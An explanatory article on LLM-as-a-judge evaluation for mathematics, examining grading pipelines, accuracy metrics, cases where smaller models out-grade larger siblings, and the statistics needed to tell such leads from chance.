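# Validating Language Models as Judges, and Why Smaller Models Sometimes Grade Mathematics Better than Larger Ones

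## What does a language model do when it grades a mathematical answer?

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model (LLM) to grade text written by a person or another model. The grading model is the judge, the author of the graded text is the candidate, and the judge's decision on one answer is its verdict, which may be a word such as "correct" or a score. Developers use judges to compare models on tests and to provide the reward signal for training new ones, and some teachers' tools use them to mark student work. Judges are useful because human graders are slow and expensive, and simple checking programs can handle only answers in a predictable form.

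Larger models usually grade better than smaller ones, but sometimes a smaller model grades more accurately than a larger one from the same family. These size reversals occur especially in mathematics and reasoning. A reversal may reflect a real difference in grading skill, or it may come from one of the steps between the candidate's answer and the published accuracy figure, several of which have little to do with mathematics.

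### Agreement with people and recognition of correct answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using language models as judges and gave it its first systematic test. The study tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would prefer the same chatbot answers as people do. Its MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, one of which is mathematics. GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers in 85% of cases, and the labellers agreed with each other in 81%. Including ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The method became respectable because of the paper's headline result of "over 80% agreement", which excludes ties.

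A preference vote records which answer a reader liked, however, and on a hard problem the reader may not know which answer is right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that people who vote under time pressure tend to favour the longer or more plausible answer. They built 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong, 56 of them in mathematics. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, later tested 21 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. All 21 agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench between 79% and 85% of the time, but their scores on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, went from 84% on MT-Bench to 66% on JudgeBench, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 85% to 96%. GPT-4o fell from 83% to 67%, although part of that drop may be because Tan and colleagues drew the answer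 pairs from GPT-4o's own output. A judge's agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether it can identify the correct answer.

Zheng and colleagues found the same gap in their own data. In one of their examples, a school arithmetic problem, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One candidate answered $115 and another $295, and GPT-4 judged the $295 answer correct. Its explanation gave the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem without the candidates' answers, it got $280.

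### The bookstore problem, step by step

A verdict like that one is one step in a longer process. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) document one such process in unusual detail. They tested 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Suppose the $295 answer went through their pipeline.

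The candidate first writes a solution, which in this pipeline can be up to 1,024 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It is instructed to put its final answer after a row of hash signs. Problems can arise before any judge is involved, because a long solution may hit the limit before it reaches an answer, or the candidate may put the answer in an unexpected place.

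A program then builds the judge's prompt from the question, a reference answer (a known correct answer or solution, here one that ends in 280), the candidate's text, and an instruction to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect judge will return wrong verdicts. The instruction's wording also affects scores. In Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a test in which models grade handwritten undergraduate work, the testers added one sentence telling the judge not to give students the benefit of the doubt. This moved scores by up to 4.5 points and changed the ranking of the five models they reran.

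Next the judge generates text one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and on what it has already written. The verdict is part of this text; the model has no separate grading mechanism. Laddha and colleagues ran judges with two reasoning budgets, which limit the number of tokens a judge may write, including its verdict. With 10 tokens, the judge has to answer in one word. With 8,192, it can reason first, and the verdict then depends on that reasoning, including any mistakes in it. GPT-4 made its mistake on the bookstore problem while reasoning. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistake to the candidates' answers in the prompt, which is plausible because the wrong total exactly matched one of them.

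A second program has to find the verdict in the judge's text. SLMJury's program tries six rules in order, looking first for a boxed "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", then for the same words in bold, then for a labelled verdict. The last rule takes the final occurrence of either word, so it would count an unboxed "295 is not correct" as an acceptance. If no rule matches, the program records "Undefined", which earns the judge no credit. SAGE instead has another model, GPT-5, read each response and compare it with the answer key, so GPT-5's reading errors also affect the result.

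The last step is to compare the judge's grade with a gold label, the grade that the testers treat as true. SLMJury makes its gold labels with a program, which here extracts 295 from the candidate's text, removes symbols such as the dollar sign, compares the number with 280 and marks the answer incorrect. A judge that accepted the answer has therefore made an error. These programs also make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that one half and 0.5 are equal, yet a checker that compares strings may reject one of them, and a judge that rightly accepts the answer is then marked wrong. Tan and colleagues found such formatting errors in their own labels and discarded every answer on which the program and a second model disagreed. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had at least two people label each answer, with a third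 to settle disputes.

A judge's published accuracy therefore measures the whole grading process, including the program that extracts the verdict from the model's output. If any step favors a smaller model, that model can score higher than a larger one that is better at both mathematics and grading. For example, the larger model may write longer responses that the program misreads.

### Kinds of judging task

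"Judging" covers several different jobs. *SoK* (2026), a review of the grading of legal answers, sorts them by what the judge measures an answer against. This can be a known correct answer, a rival answer, or a set of criteria, either general or specific to the task, and some judges are given none of these.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, usually with a tie as a third option. Zheng and colleagues' bookstore example shows a weakness of this method in mathematics, because both answers were wrong and the prompt had no verdict for that. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the judge must decide whether both, one or neither of two solutions is correct. Older judges in that test tended to choose the wrong answer when it came from the stronger candidate. Comparison can also lead to position bias, where the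 judge favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one solution and decides whether it is right. Most marking of mathematics and most reward checking in training use this method.

Having a reference answer changes the judge's job even more. Without one, the judge has to work out what is correct for itself, whereas with one, if the question has a single answer, it mostly has to recognise whether two expressions mean the same thing. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers to each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given as a reference a solution it had produced in a separate session. The sample is tiny, but later results point the same way. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that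 GPT-4 Turbo, working without the true answers, made far too many errors on competition mathematics and logic puzzles to serve as a judge there. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of factual answers reached a class-balanced accuracy (defined below) of 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference nor source material.

A reference does not always help a judge. In the same work, a reference summary did not help in judging other summaries (0.552 with it, 0.565 without), presumably because a text has many acceptable summaries. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false references and found that a judge may also disregard a reference that contradicts what the judge learned in training.

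Proofs, like summaries, can take many valid forms. Grading a proof and checking a final answer are different skills, so a result on one should not be read as a result on the other. VerifyBench leaves proofs out. A final-answer checker accepts a solution that reaches the right answer, 280, through two errors that cancel out, but a proof grader has to catch both errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs with grades from 0 to 7. They tested judges in a "Full" setting, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and in a "Blind" setting with neither. The gold labels are less certain than in final-answer checking, as two expert graders gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and came within one point on 85%.

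A marking scheme, or rubric, breaks the grade into smaller decisions. In SAGE, each rubric item is a possible deduction, and the judge reports which ones apply. In one sample problem, on Legendre polynomials, a student sets up every sum correctly but simplifies one result to ¾x² − ½ instead of 3⁄2x² − ½. The correct grading deducts two points for that mistake and nothing else. Rubrics can also cause grading errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the team behind the MathArena platform, reports that small flaws in the wording of the platform's rubrics often misled a jury of three leading models and caused much of the jury's disagreement with human graders.

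### Counting right and wrong verdicts

When the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", a judge can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, while class-balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and TNR.

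The counts below are invented, as an illustration. Each judge grades the same 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | TPR | TNR | Plain accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76 | 8 | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
| Judge B | 64 | 18 | 80% | 90% | 82% | 85% |
| A judge that accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

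Judge A has the higher plain accuracy, even though it accepts more than half of the wrong answers. This happens with real judges too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge had higher plain accuracy than the other (90% against 85%) but caught fewer of the violations (57% against 76%).

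Another reason Collot and colleagues prefer class-balanced accuracy is that a judge's errors shrink the measured gap between candidates. If a candidate answers a share x of the questions correctly, the judge will mark a share TPR·x + (1 − TNR)·(1 − x) as correct. The true gap between two candidates is therefore multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.35 for Judge A and 0.70 for Judge B. A true gap of ten points appears as 3.5 points under A and 7 under B.

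Many published comparisons of judges, including SLMJury, nevertheless use plain accuracy, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the two candidates whose answers were judged in SLMJury got 95.45% and 82.49% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 89%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 89.20% with the 10-token budget, which on its own is no evidence that it can grade.

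Class-balanced accuracy has its own bias and can favor stricter judges. About 87% of SAGE's checks concern deductions that do not apply, so catching a real error counts for roughly seven times as much as correctly withholding a deduction. It is still the better single number for choosing a judge, but reports should also include the two rates it averages.

### What "larger sibling" can mean

The sizes of open models are public. Alibaba's Qwen3 judges in SLMJury range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one generation, which is about as clean a size comparison as the literature offers. But even a public count can be ambiguous. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It scored 94.0% on VerifyBench, the same as the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

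Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the sizes of their leading commercial models secret, so researchers estimate size from product tier or price. Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of price, are presumably also in descending order of size. But price is an unreliable measure of size. In the price list that Norman and colleagues compiled in April 2026, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters cost $0.15 per million input tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, with 8 billion, cost $0.20. The total cost of a grading job is even less reliable because it also depends on how much the judge writes. On SAGE, Haiku 5.5 used about 45,000 tokens per test and Opus 5.5 about 26,000. Tier and price are reasonable proxies for size mainly when comparing one developer's models at a single date.

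Differences in model generation also complicate the comparison. With the long reasoning budget in SLMJury, Qwen3-4B graded more accurately than Qwen2.5-7B, 87.8% against 86.6%. The smaller model is also newer, so its lead may reflect better training rather than size. Training can matter even between models of the same size. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning both have 14 billion parameters, but with the long budget they scored 87.2% and 88.2%. That one-point gap is twice the gap between the 8-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen3 under the same budget (87.4% and 87.9%). A smaller model's lead of about a point is therefore hard to attribute to its size unless both models belong to the same generation of a family and, as far as outsiders can tell, were trained the same way.

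## How often do smaller models grade better than their larger siblings?

Smaller models seldom grade better than their larger siblings. Three recent studies of mathematical grading each tested several pairs of siblings, and the smaller model did better in 10 of 111 comparisons. Seven of those ten involve one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The exact count depends on which models one counts as siblings and how one averages over tests.

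### The usual pattern

Early evidence favoured large judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models and two text-matching programs grade nine candidates' answers to 400 trivia questions, using reference answers. This task is easy for people. Each of three human graders agreed with the majority of the three on about 98.5% of answers, so when a judge disagreed with the human label, the judge was nearly always wrong. The study measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100 when two graders always agree. The human graders scored 96. Only GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 reached the high 80s. Llama 3 8B scored 59, although its raw agreement with people was above 80%.

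Small judges did much better at ranking the candidates. Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 66, but its ranking of the nine candidates had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. A program that only checked whether the candidate's text contained the reference answer reached 0.99. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to consistent bias, because a judge that is equally harsh on everyone gives wrong scores but keeps the order intact. The candidates ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they must have been fairly easy to rank. A small judge may therefore be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but still be a poor choice for marking individual answers.

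Those models are now obsolete, but larger judges still usually do better. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested judges on terminal tasks, which an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each judge scored 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at a task, and the attempt it scored highest counted as its pick. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, its pick had succeeded 54% of the time on one set of tasks, compared with 42% for a random pick. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, were substantially better at finding the successful attempts. The gap can be modest in mathematics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models were within about ten points of frontier models on olympiad proofs.

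The olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues directly compares the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, with reasoning mode off. Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in correct proofs to match a target score, which served as the gold label. The study measured agreement with these labels using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the 27B model scored 0.36 and the 9B model 0.02. After both were trained on graded proofs of this kind, they scored 0.47 and 0.35, so training closed much of the gap between them.

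Without the reference and the marking scheme, the untrained 9B model scored 0.06 and the 27B model −0.11. The smaller model scored higher, but neither agreed with the gold labels appreciably more than chance would predict. The 27B model's grades were on average 3.4 points too low on a scale of 0 to 7. On the proofs with errors planted by people, some small judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the reference material. Ospanov and colleagues found that in these cases the models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead. A reference can therefore widen the gap between a large judge and a small one.

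*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) shows how little data some size comparisons rest on. It compared judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with a majority vote over sampled answers. On 150 GSM8K questions, the 1.5B judge disagreed with the majority 30 times, the 3B judge 17 times and the 7B judge 8 times, and they were usually wrong when they did. On harder problems from MATH-500, in disagreements where either the judge or the majority was right, the 3B judge was right 3.6% of the time and the 1.5B judge 9.5%. The smaller judge did better here, but the two judges disagreed with the majority only 48 and 55 times.

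### Sixteen small judges with reference answers

SLMJury allows a much larger count. Laddha and colleagues tested sixteen judges from the LLaMA 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. Two candidates, one strong and one weaker, each answered 32,412 questions, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per reasoning budget. Three of the eight data sets are mathematical. GSM8K has 1,319 school word problems, GSM-Plus has 10,552 altered versions of such problems (for example, with changed numbers or with fractions in place of whole numbers), and MATH has 5,000 competition problems. The other five cover school science, common sense and popular misconceptions. On the mathematical sets, the judge received a full worked solution as its reference.

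Thirteen of the judges can answer within ten tokens, while the other three always reason first. With a ten-token limit, the published averages for Qwen3 rise with model size, from 67.9% for the 0.6B model through 84.1%, 87.6% and 89.0% to 89.5% for the 14B model. On individual data sets, however, a smaller model sometimes scores higher than a larger one. The first three rows below show all of these reversals on mathematics, and the last two show the most striking ones from other subjects.

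| Data set | Smaller judge | Larger sibling | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | Qwen3-4B, 97.74% | Qwen3-8B, 94.45% | 3.29 |
| GSM-Plus | Qwen3-4B, 97.74% | Qwen3-14B, 96.20% | 1.54 |
| MATH | Phi-4-mini (3.8B), 93.33% | Phi-4 (14B), 92.12% | 1.21 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | Qwen3-1.7B, 85.87% | Qwen3-4B, 71.43% | 14.44 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78.43% | Qwen2.5-7B, 60.84% | 17.59 |

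The thirteen judges form 17 pairs within families, which gives 51 comparisons on the three mathematical sets. The smaller judge won 3 of them, or 6%. With the long reasoning budget, it won 9. The LLaMA group mixes versions 3.1 and 3.2, so its pairs are not strictly of one generation, but none of the smaller judges' wins came from this group.

In this study, reversals were about four times as common outside mathematics as in it, despite their reputation for occurring in mathematics. On the five other data sets, the smaller judge won 21 of 85 comparisons, 11 of them within the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 95.9% on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suspect that it was trained heavily on mathematics, though they did not test this. The large leads in the last two rows of the table therefore seem to come more from the larger model failing when it had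 to give one-word verdicts than from unusual skill in the smaller one.

The reversals in mathematics are smaller and occur among scores near the top of the scale. On GSM-Plus, Qwen3-4B gave 325 more correct verdicts than the 14B model, out of 21,104. On the original GSM8K problems, the 4B model scored slightly below both larger models (98.33%, against 98.45% and 98.90%). Altering the problems changed the order, even though the judge's task was still to compare a final answer with a reference.

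The caption of the detailed results describes the published averages as plain means over the eight data sets, but the numbers do not match. For Qwen3-4B with the short budget, the plain mean is 85.17%, but the table gives 87.56%, which is the mean weighted by the number of questions in each data set. With this weighting, GSM-Plus and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, make up 64% of the average.

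Overall scores rise steadily with model size when the average is weighted, but in an unweighted average the 1.7B model (85.58%) beats the 4B model (85.17%). On mathematics alone, Qwen3-4B has the highest average of the five Qwen3 judges under either method, at 96.6%, while the 14B model scores 95.8% with weighting and 96.4% without. These figures favor the 4B model for short mathematical verdicts, although its advantage comes entirely from GSM-Plus.

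### Judging without a reference answer

Qwen3-4B also did well in a harder kind of test. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a question and a candidate's answer, with no reference, and asked whether the answer was correct. For the MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and the researchers selected roughly equal numbers of right and wrong ones according to the data set's own solutions. They published results for three categories, with accuracies that correspond to about 190 answers in algebra, 130 in number theory and 180 in counting and probability. The results for the ordinary Qwen3 models, converted back into numbers of correct verdicts, are as follows.

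| Judge | Algebra (of 190) | Number theory (of 130) | Counting and probability (of 180) | Total (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99 | 71 | 100 | 270 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 110 | 73 | 107 | 290 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 96 | 134 | 352 |
| Qwen3-8B | 109 | 82 | 120 | 311 |
| Qwen3-14B | 127 | 90 | 128 | 345 |
| Qwen3-32B | 145 | 115 | 160 | 420 |

A judge that accepted everything would get 257 of the 500 right, so the smallest model is close to useless. Qwen3-4B beats the 8B model in all three categories and the 14B model in two. Among Google's Gemma 3 judges, which have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the larger model always does better. Across both families, the smaller model wins 6 of 54 comparisons, and five of those wins belong to Qwen3-4B.

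Nearly all of the difference between the 4B and 8B models comes from how they graded wrong answers. The 4B model rejected 104 of the 243 wrong answers, while the 8B model rejected only 58 and accepted most answers, whether right or wrong. Both models accepted almost all the correct answers (248 and 253 of 257).

The 8B model seems to have done unusually badly in this set-up, which would make the 4B model look better than it is. Bi and colleagues describe the 8B model as an outlier. When they added instructions telling the judge to reason in a particular style, such as deductively, the 8B model's rating fell in every category with every style. With the models' reasoning mode switched on, the 4B model still gave more correct verdicts than the 8B model (340 against 317). But the order changed when several copies of a model, each with a different style of reasoning, criticised one another's verdicts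 and then voted. Under that procedure the 14B model got 433 right, the 8B model 422 and the 4B model 414, so the larger models could evidently do better than their first verdicts suggested.

The reversal did not extend to science. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Qwen3 judges' accuracy rose with every step in size, from 79% at 0.6B to 87% at 14B. In SLMJury, by contrast, Qwen3's reversals also occurred in science and common sense. The subject alone therefore does not determine where a reversal appears. The two studies used different candidates and prompts, and only SLMJury supplied references.

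Qwen3-4B stands out in both studies, which could mean that something about this particular model suits it to grading. The studies are not fully independent, since Gaurav Srivastava is an author of both. They are also weak evidence about small models in general, because the 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3 never beat a larger sibling in SLMJury's ten-token mathematics results.

Counting models of different generations as siblings would make reversals look far more common than they are. In JudgeBoard, for example, Qwen3-4B graded more accurately in all three categories than Qwen2.5-72B, an older model eighteen times its size.

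### Handwritten university mathematics

The best current example comes from commercial models on SAGE, Vals AI's test of grading student work in partial differential equations, linear algebra and computer science. The score in each subject is class-balanced accuracy, so half of it depends on the share of real errors the judge caught. A response that fails or comes back empty counts as wrong on every item. The overall score weights computer science at 50%, linear algebra at 30% and differential equations at 20%.

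On November 19, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the table of thirty models with 91.30%. Claude Haiku 5.5 came third with 89.83% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came tenth with 88.03%, so Haiku beat one of its two presumably larger siblings and lost to the other. The full test cost $3.93 with Haiku, $39.10 with Sonnet and $69.08 with Opus.

Haiku leads Sonnet by 1.8 points, a gap Sonnet could close by catching three or four more errors in linear algebra. That set contains only 27 real errors, so catching one more raises the share of errors caught by 3.7 points, the subject score by half of that, and the overall score by about 0.56 points. Vals AI reports that Sonnet noticed most of the errors it let pass in that set but treated them as typos or small ambiguities, which suggests leniency more than weak mathematics. Sonnet also ranked higher under the benchmark's previous scoring rule, which measured the share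 of submissions graded without any mistake.

SAGE has three other pairs in which the version numbers match and the product names suggest which model is larger. The apparently larger model scores higher in all three: Qwen 3.5 397B beats Qwen 3.5 Flash (85.53% to 84.91%), Inkling 2 Small beats Inkling 2 Mini (88.57% to 85.89%), and MiMo V2.6 Pro beats MiMo V2.6 Flash (84.45% to 83.26%). Including the three Claude pairs, the apparently smaller model scores higher in one pair out of six.

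The gap is larger between two Qwen models of different versions, with Qwen 3.7 Plus scoring 89.15% and Qwen 3.8 Max 81.76%. Max is presumably the larger model, since it cost about four times as much to run while writing almost the same number of tokens. It is also newer, so a later generation can't explain the smaller model's lead. Max may be more lenient, or something in its training or default settings may have made it a worse grader. The two versions could differ in too many ways to call the gap an effect of size.

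### Algebra solutions with an answer key

Two smaller models graded algebra more accurately than a larger one in a 2025 study, but the result is less impressive on inspection. *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) tested three OpenAI models as judges on 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions. Six language models, standing in for students, wrote the solutions, and people graded them all by hand. Each judge saw the solution and the correct answer and replied "True" or "False". GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the human grades in 94.4% of cases, GPT-4.1-nano in 92.3% and GPT-4o in 90.6%. Taking the majority of ten verdicts raised the scores slightly and left the order unchanged.

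GPT-4o is presumably the largest of the three models, but it is from an earlier generation. The only siblings are GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, and the larger one, mini, graded better. The study did not include the full GPT-4.1, so it cannot show whether mini would have graded better than that model.

GPT-4o's deficit against nano also comes from just two questions. Each model did better on ten of the twenty, but GPT-4o agreed with the human grades only 67% of the time on question 6, compared with 93% for nano, and 75% of the time on question 13, compared with 95%. Without those two questions, GPT-4o would have led nano by 92.8% to 92.0%, though mini would still have been first with 95.3%. GPT-4o accepted far too many answers to both questions. It marked 44% of the solutions to question 6 as correct, while the human graders accepted 17%. With only twenty questions, one model's poor results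 on two of them can decide the ranking, however many solutions each question has.

The gold labels may contain errors too. On question 9, the human graders accepted 90% of the solutions, while all three judges accepted about 99%. Either the models made the same mistake or the human graders applied a rule that was not clear from the answer key. The question lowered all three judges' scores by almost the same amount, so it did not affect their ranking.

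## Could the smaller model's lead be chance?

Chance could explain many of the narrower leads. A test set is a sample of the items a judge might have to grade, and another sample would give slightly different scores. Judges also sometimes change their verdict when they grade the same item again. A lead of a point or two is therefore often too small to rank two judges, although a few of the reversals described above are too large to be due to chance.

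A smaller model's lead can amount to only a few items. Norman and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and the presumably larger GPT-4o, on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time and GPT-4o 66.7%, a difference of 0.9 points, or about three pairs.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of items to another. For a share p of N items, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.025 for each model here. If the two models had graded separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be near 0.036, four times the lead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it would put the smaller model anywhere from 6 points behind to 8 points ahead.

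### Items on which only one judge is right

Both models graded the same items, which allows a more sensitive test. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the items on which exactly one judge was right, because the others do not help to rank the judges. Let b be the number of items on which only the smaller model was right, and c the number on which only the larger one was. If the judges are equally accurate, each of these items is equally likely to count toward b or c. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

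With many such items, it is enough to check whether (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, but with few, one should add up the exact coin-toss probabilities. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test below 25 items. The choice can matter in larger samples too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and got p = 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test.

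The published JudgeBench scores give only the difference b − c, which is about 3, but a lead that small can't be statistically significant. The p-value would be lowest if the two models differed on just three items, all in GPT-4o-mini's favour, and even then it would be 0.25. If they differed on 35 items, split 19 to 16, it would be 0.74. In the exact test, no lead of fewer than six items can be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the test set.

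The order of the answers matters far more than a three-item difference. When Norman and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of the pairs. Two earlier tests on the same 350 pairs used both orders and gave no credit for contradictory verdicts. In the original test, Tan and colleagues found GPT-4o ahead by 198 correct verdicts to 175. In *J4R* (2025), a paper on training judges, GPT-4o-mini was ahead by 178 to 176. GPT-4o's 23-item lead is the only sizeable gap in the three tests, and it would be significant if the models differed on no more than about 125 pairs, which is plausible.

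### Several answers to the same problem

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, which is false if a test set contains many answers to each problem, because a judge that misunderstands a problem may misgrade every answer to it. Resampling whole problems accounts for this. A program draws problems at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and keeps all the answers to each problem it draws. It then recalculates the gap between the judges. After several thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the gaps is a 95% confidence interval.

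In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Kotawala found a more extreme case when comparing two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions in 14 subjects. Detecting the gap reliably would take 432 questions if they were treated as independent, but 13,621 after allowing for the subjects, because the gap came mainly from a few of them.

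The algebra study by Bhandari and Pardos has the same weakness. Its 18,000 solutions answer only 20 questions, and GPT-4o's poor results on two of those questions are enough to imply a standard error of at least 1.6 points. GPT-4.1-nano's lead over GPT-4o is 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. If the solutions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

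### How many items does a comparison need?

We can work out the sample size by scoring each item +1 if only the first judge is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap in accuracy between the judges. If g is the true gap and d is the share of items on which only one judge is right, the variance of a single score is d − g², so the standard error of the measured gap over N items is √((d − g²)/N).

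The observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g².

Miller and Kotawala derive equivalent formulas. The table gives the approximate number of independent items needed.

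| Items on which only one judge is right | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,880 | 930 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. A pilot run is the best way to estimate the share d. Without one, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. The standard error of the difference between two models on the same items is about the same as that of one model's score. For JudgeBench this is 0.025, which corresponds to a d of about 22%. The 350 pairs could then reliably detect a gap of 7 points, while a gap of 0.9 points would need about 21,000 pairs. Wang's data come mostly from models answering questions and writing code, so the rule is only a rough guide for judges.

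Many standard sample-size calculators assume that the two judges graded separate items. Users may try to correct for this by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the judges. Kotawala shows that with three common tools or formulas, this correction gives only half the required number of items, for example 515 when the comparison needs 1,028.

Running each judge several times and averaging the results also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated verdicts on the same question do not count as new items, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, resamples them together.

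### Cheap judges on olympiad proofs

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used most of these methods to test whether cheap open models can replace frontier models as judges of proofs. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Each proof has an expert's grade from 0 to 7. The judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the candidate's proof, and gave a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Grades of 6 and 7 counted as passes. The main measure was how often the judge and the expert agreed on pass or fail.

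The cheap judges were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The frontier judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No cheap judge belongs to the same family as a frontier judge (Gemma and Gemini are separate families), so the results do not directly measure whether a smaller model grades better than a larger one from its own family. Grayzel chose the three cheap models on one random sample of 200 proofs and tested them on another 200, so the selection did not inflate the test results. The cheap judges then graded all 1,000 proofs, but the budget did not allow this for the frontier judges.

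| Judge or rule | First run, 200 proofs | Mean of four runs, same 200 | All 1,000 proofs | Cost per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 84.2% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | 87.3% | $0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 80.1% | $0.71 |
| Majority of the three | 85.5% | 87.4% | 86.3% | $1.73 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.9% | $1.73 |
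| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | – | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | – | – | $28.61 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | – | 65.9% | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored two points higher than Opus at about a hundredth of the cost. Gemini scored 84.0% at its default setting, for $7.07, and extra reasoning quadrupled that cost without changing the score.

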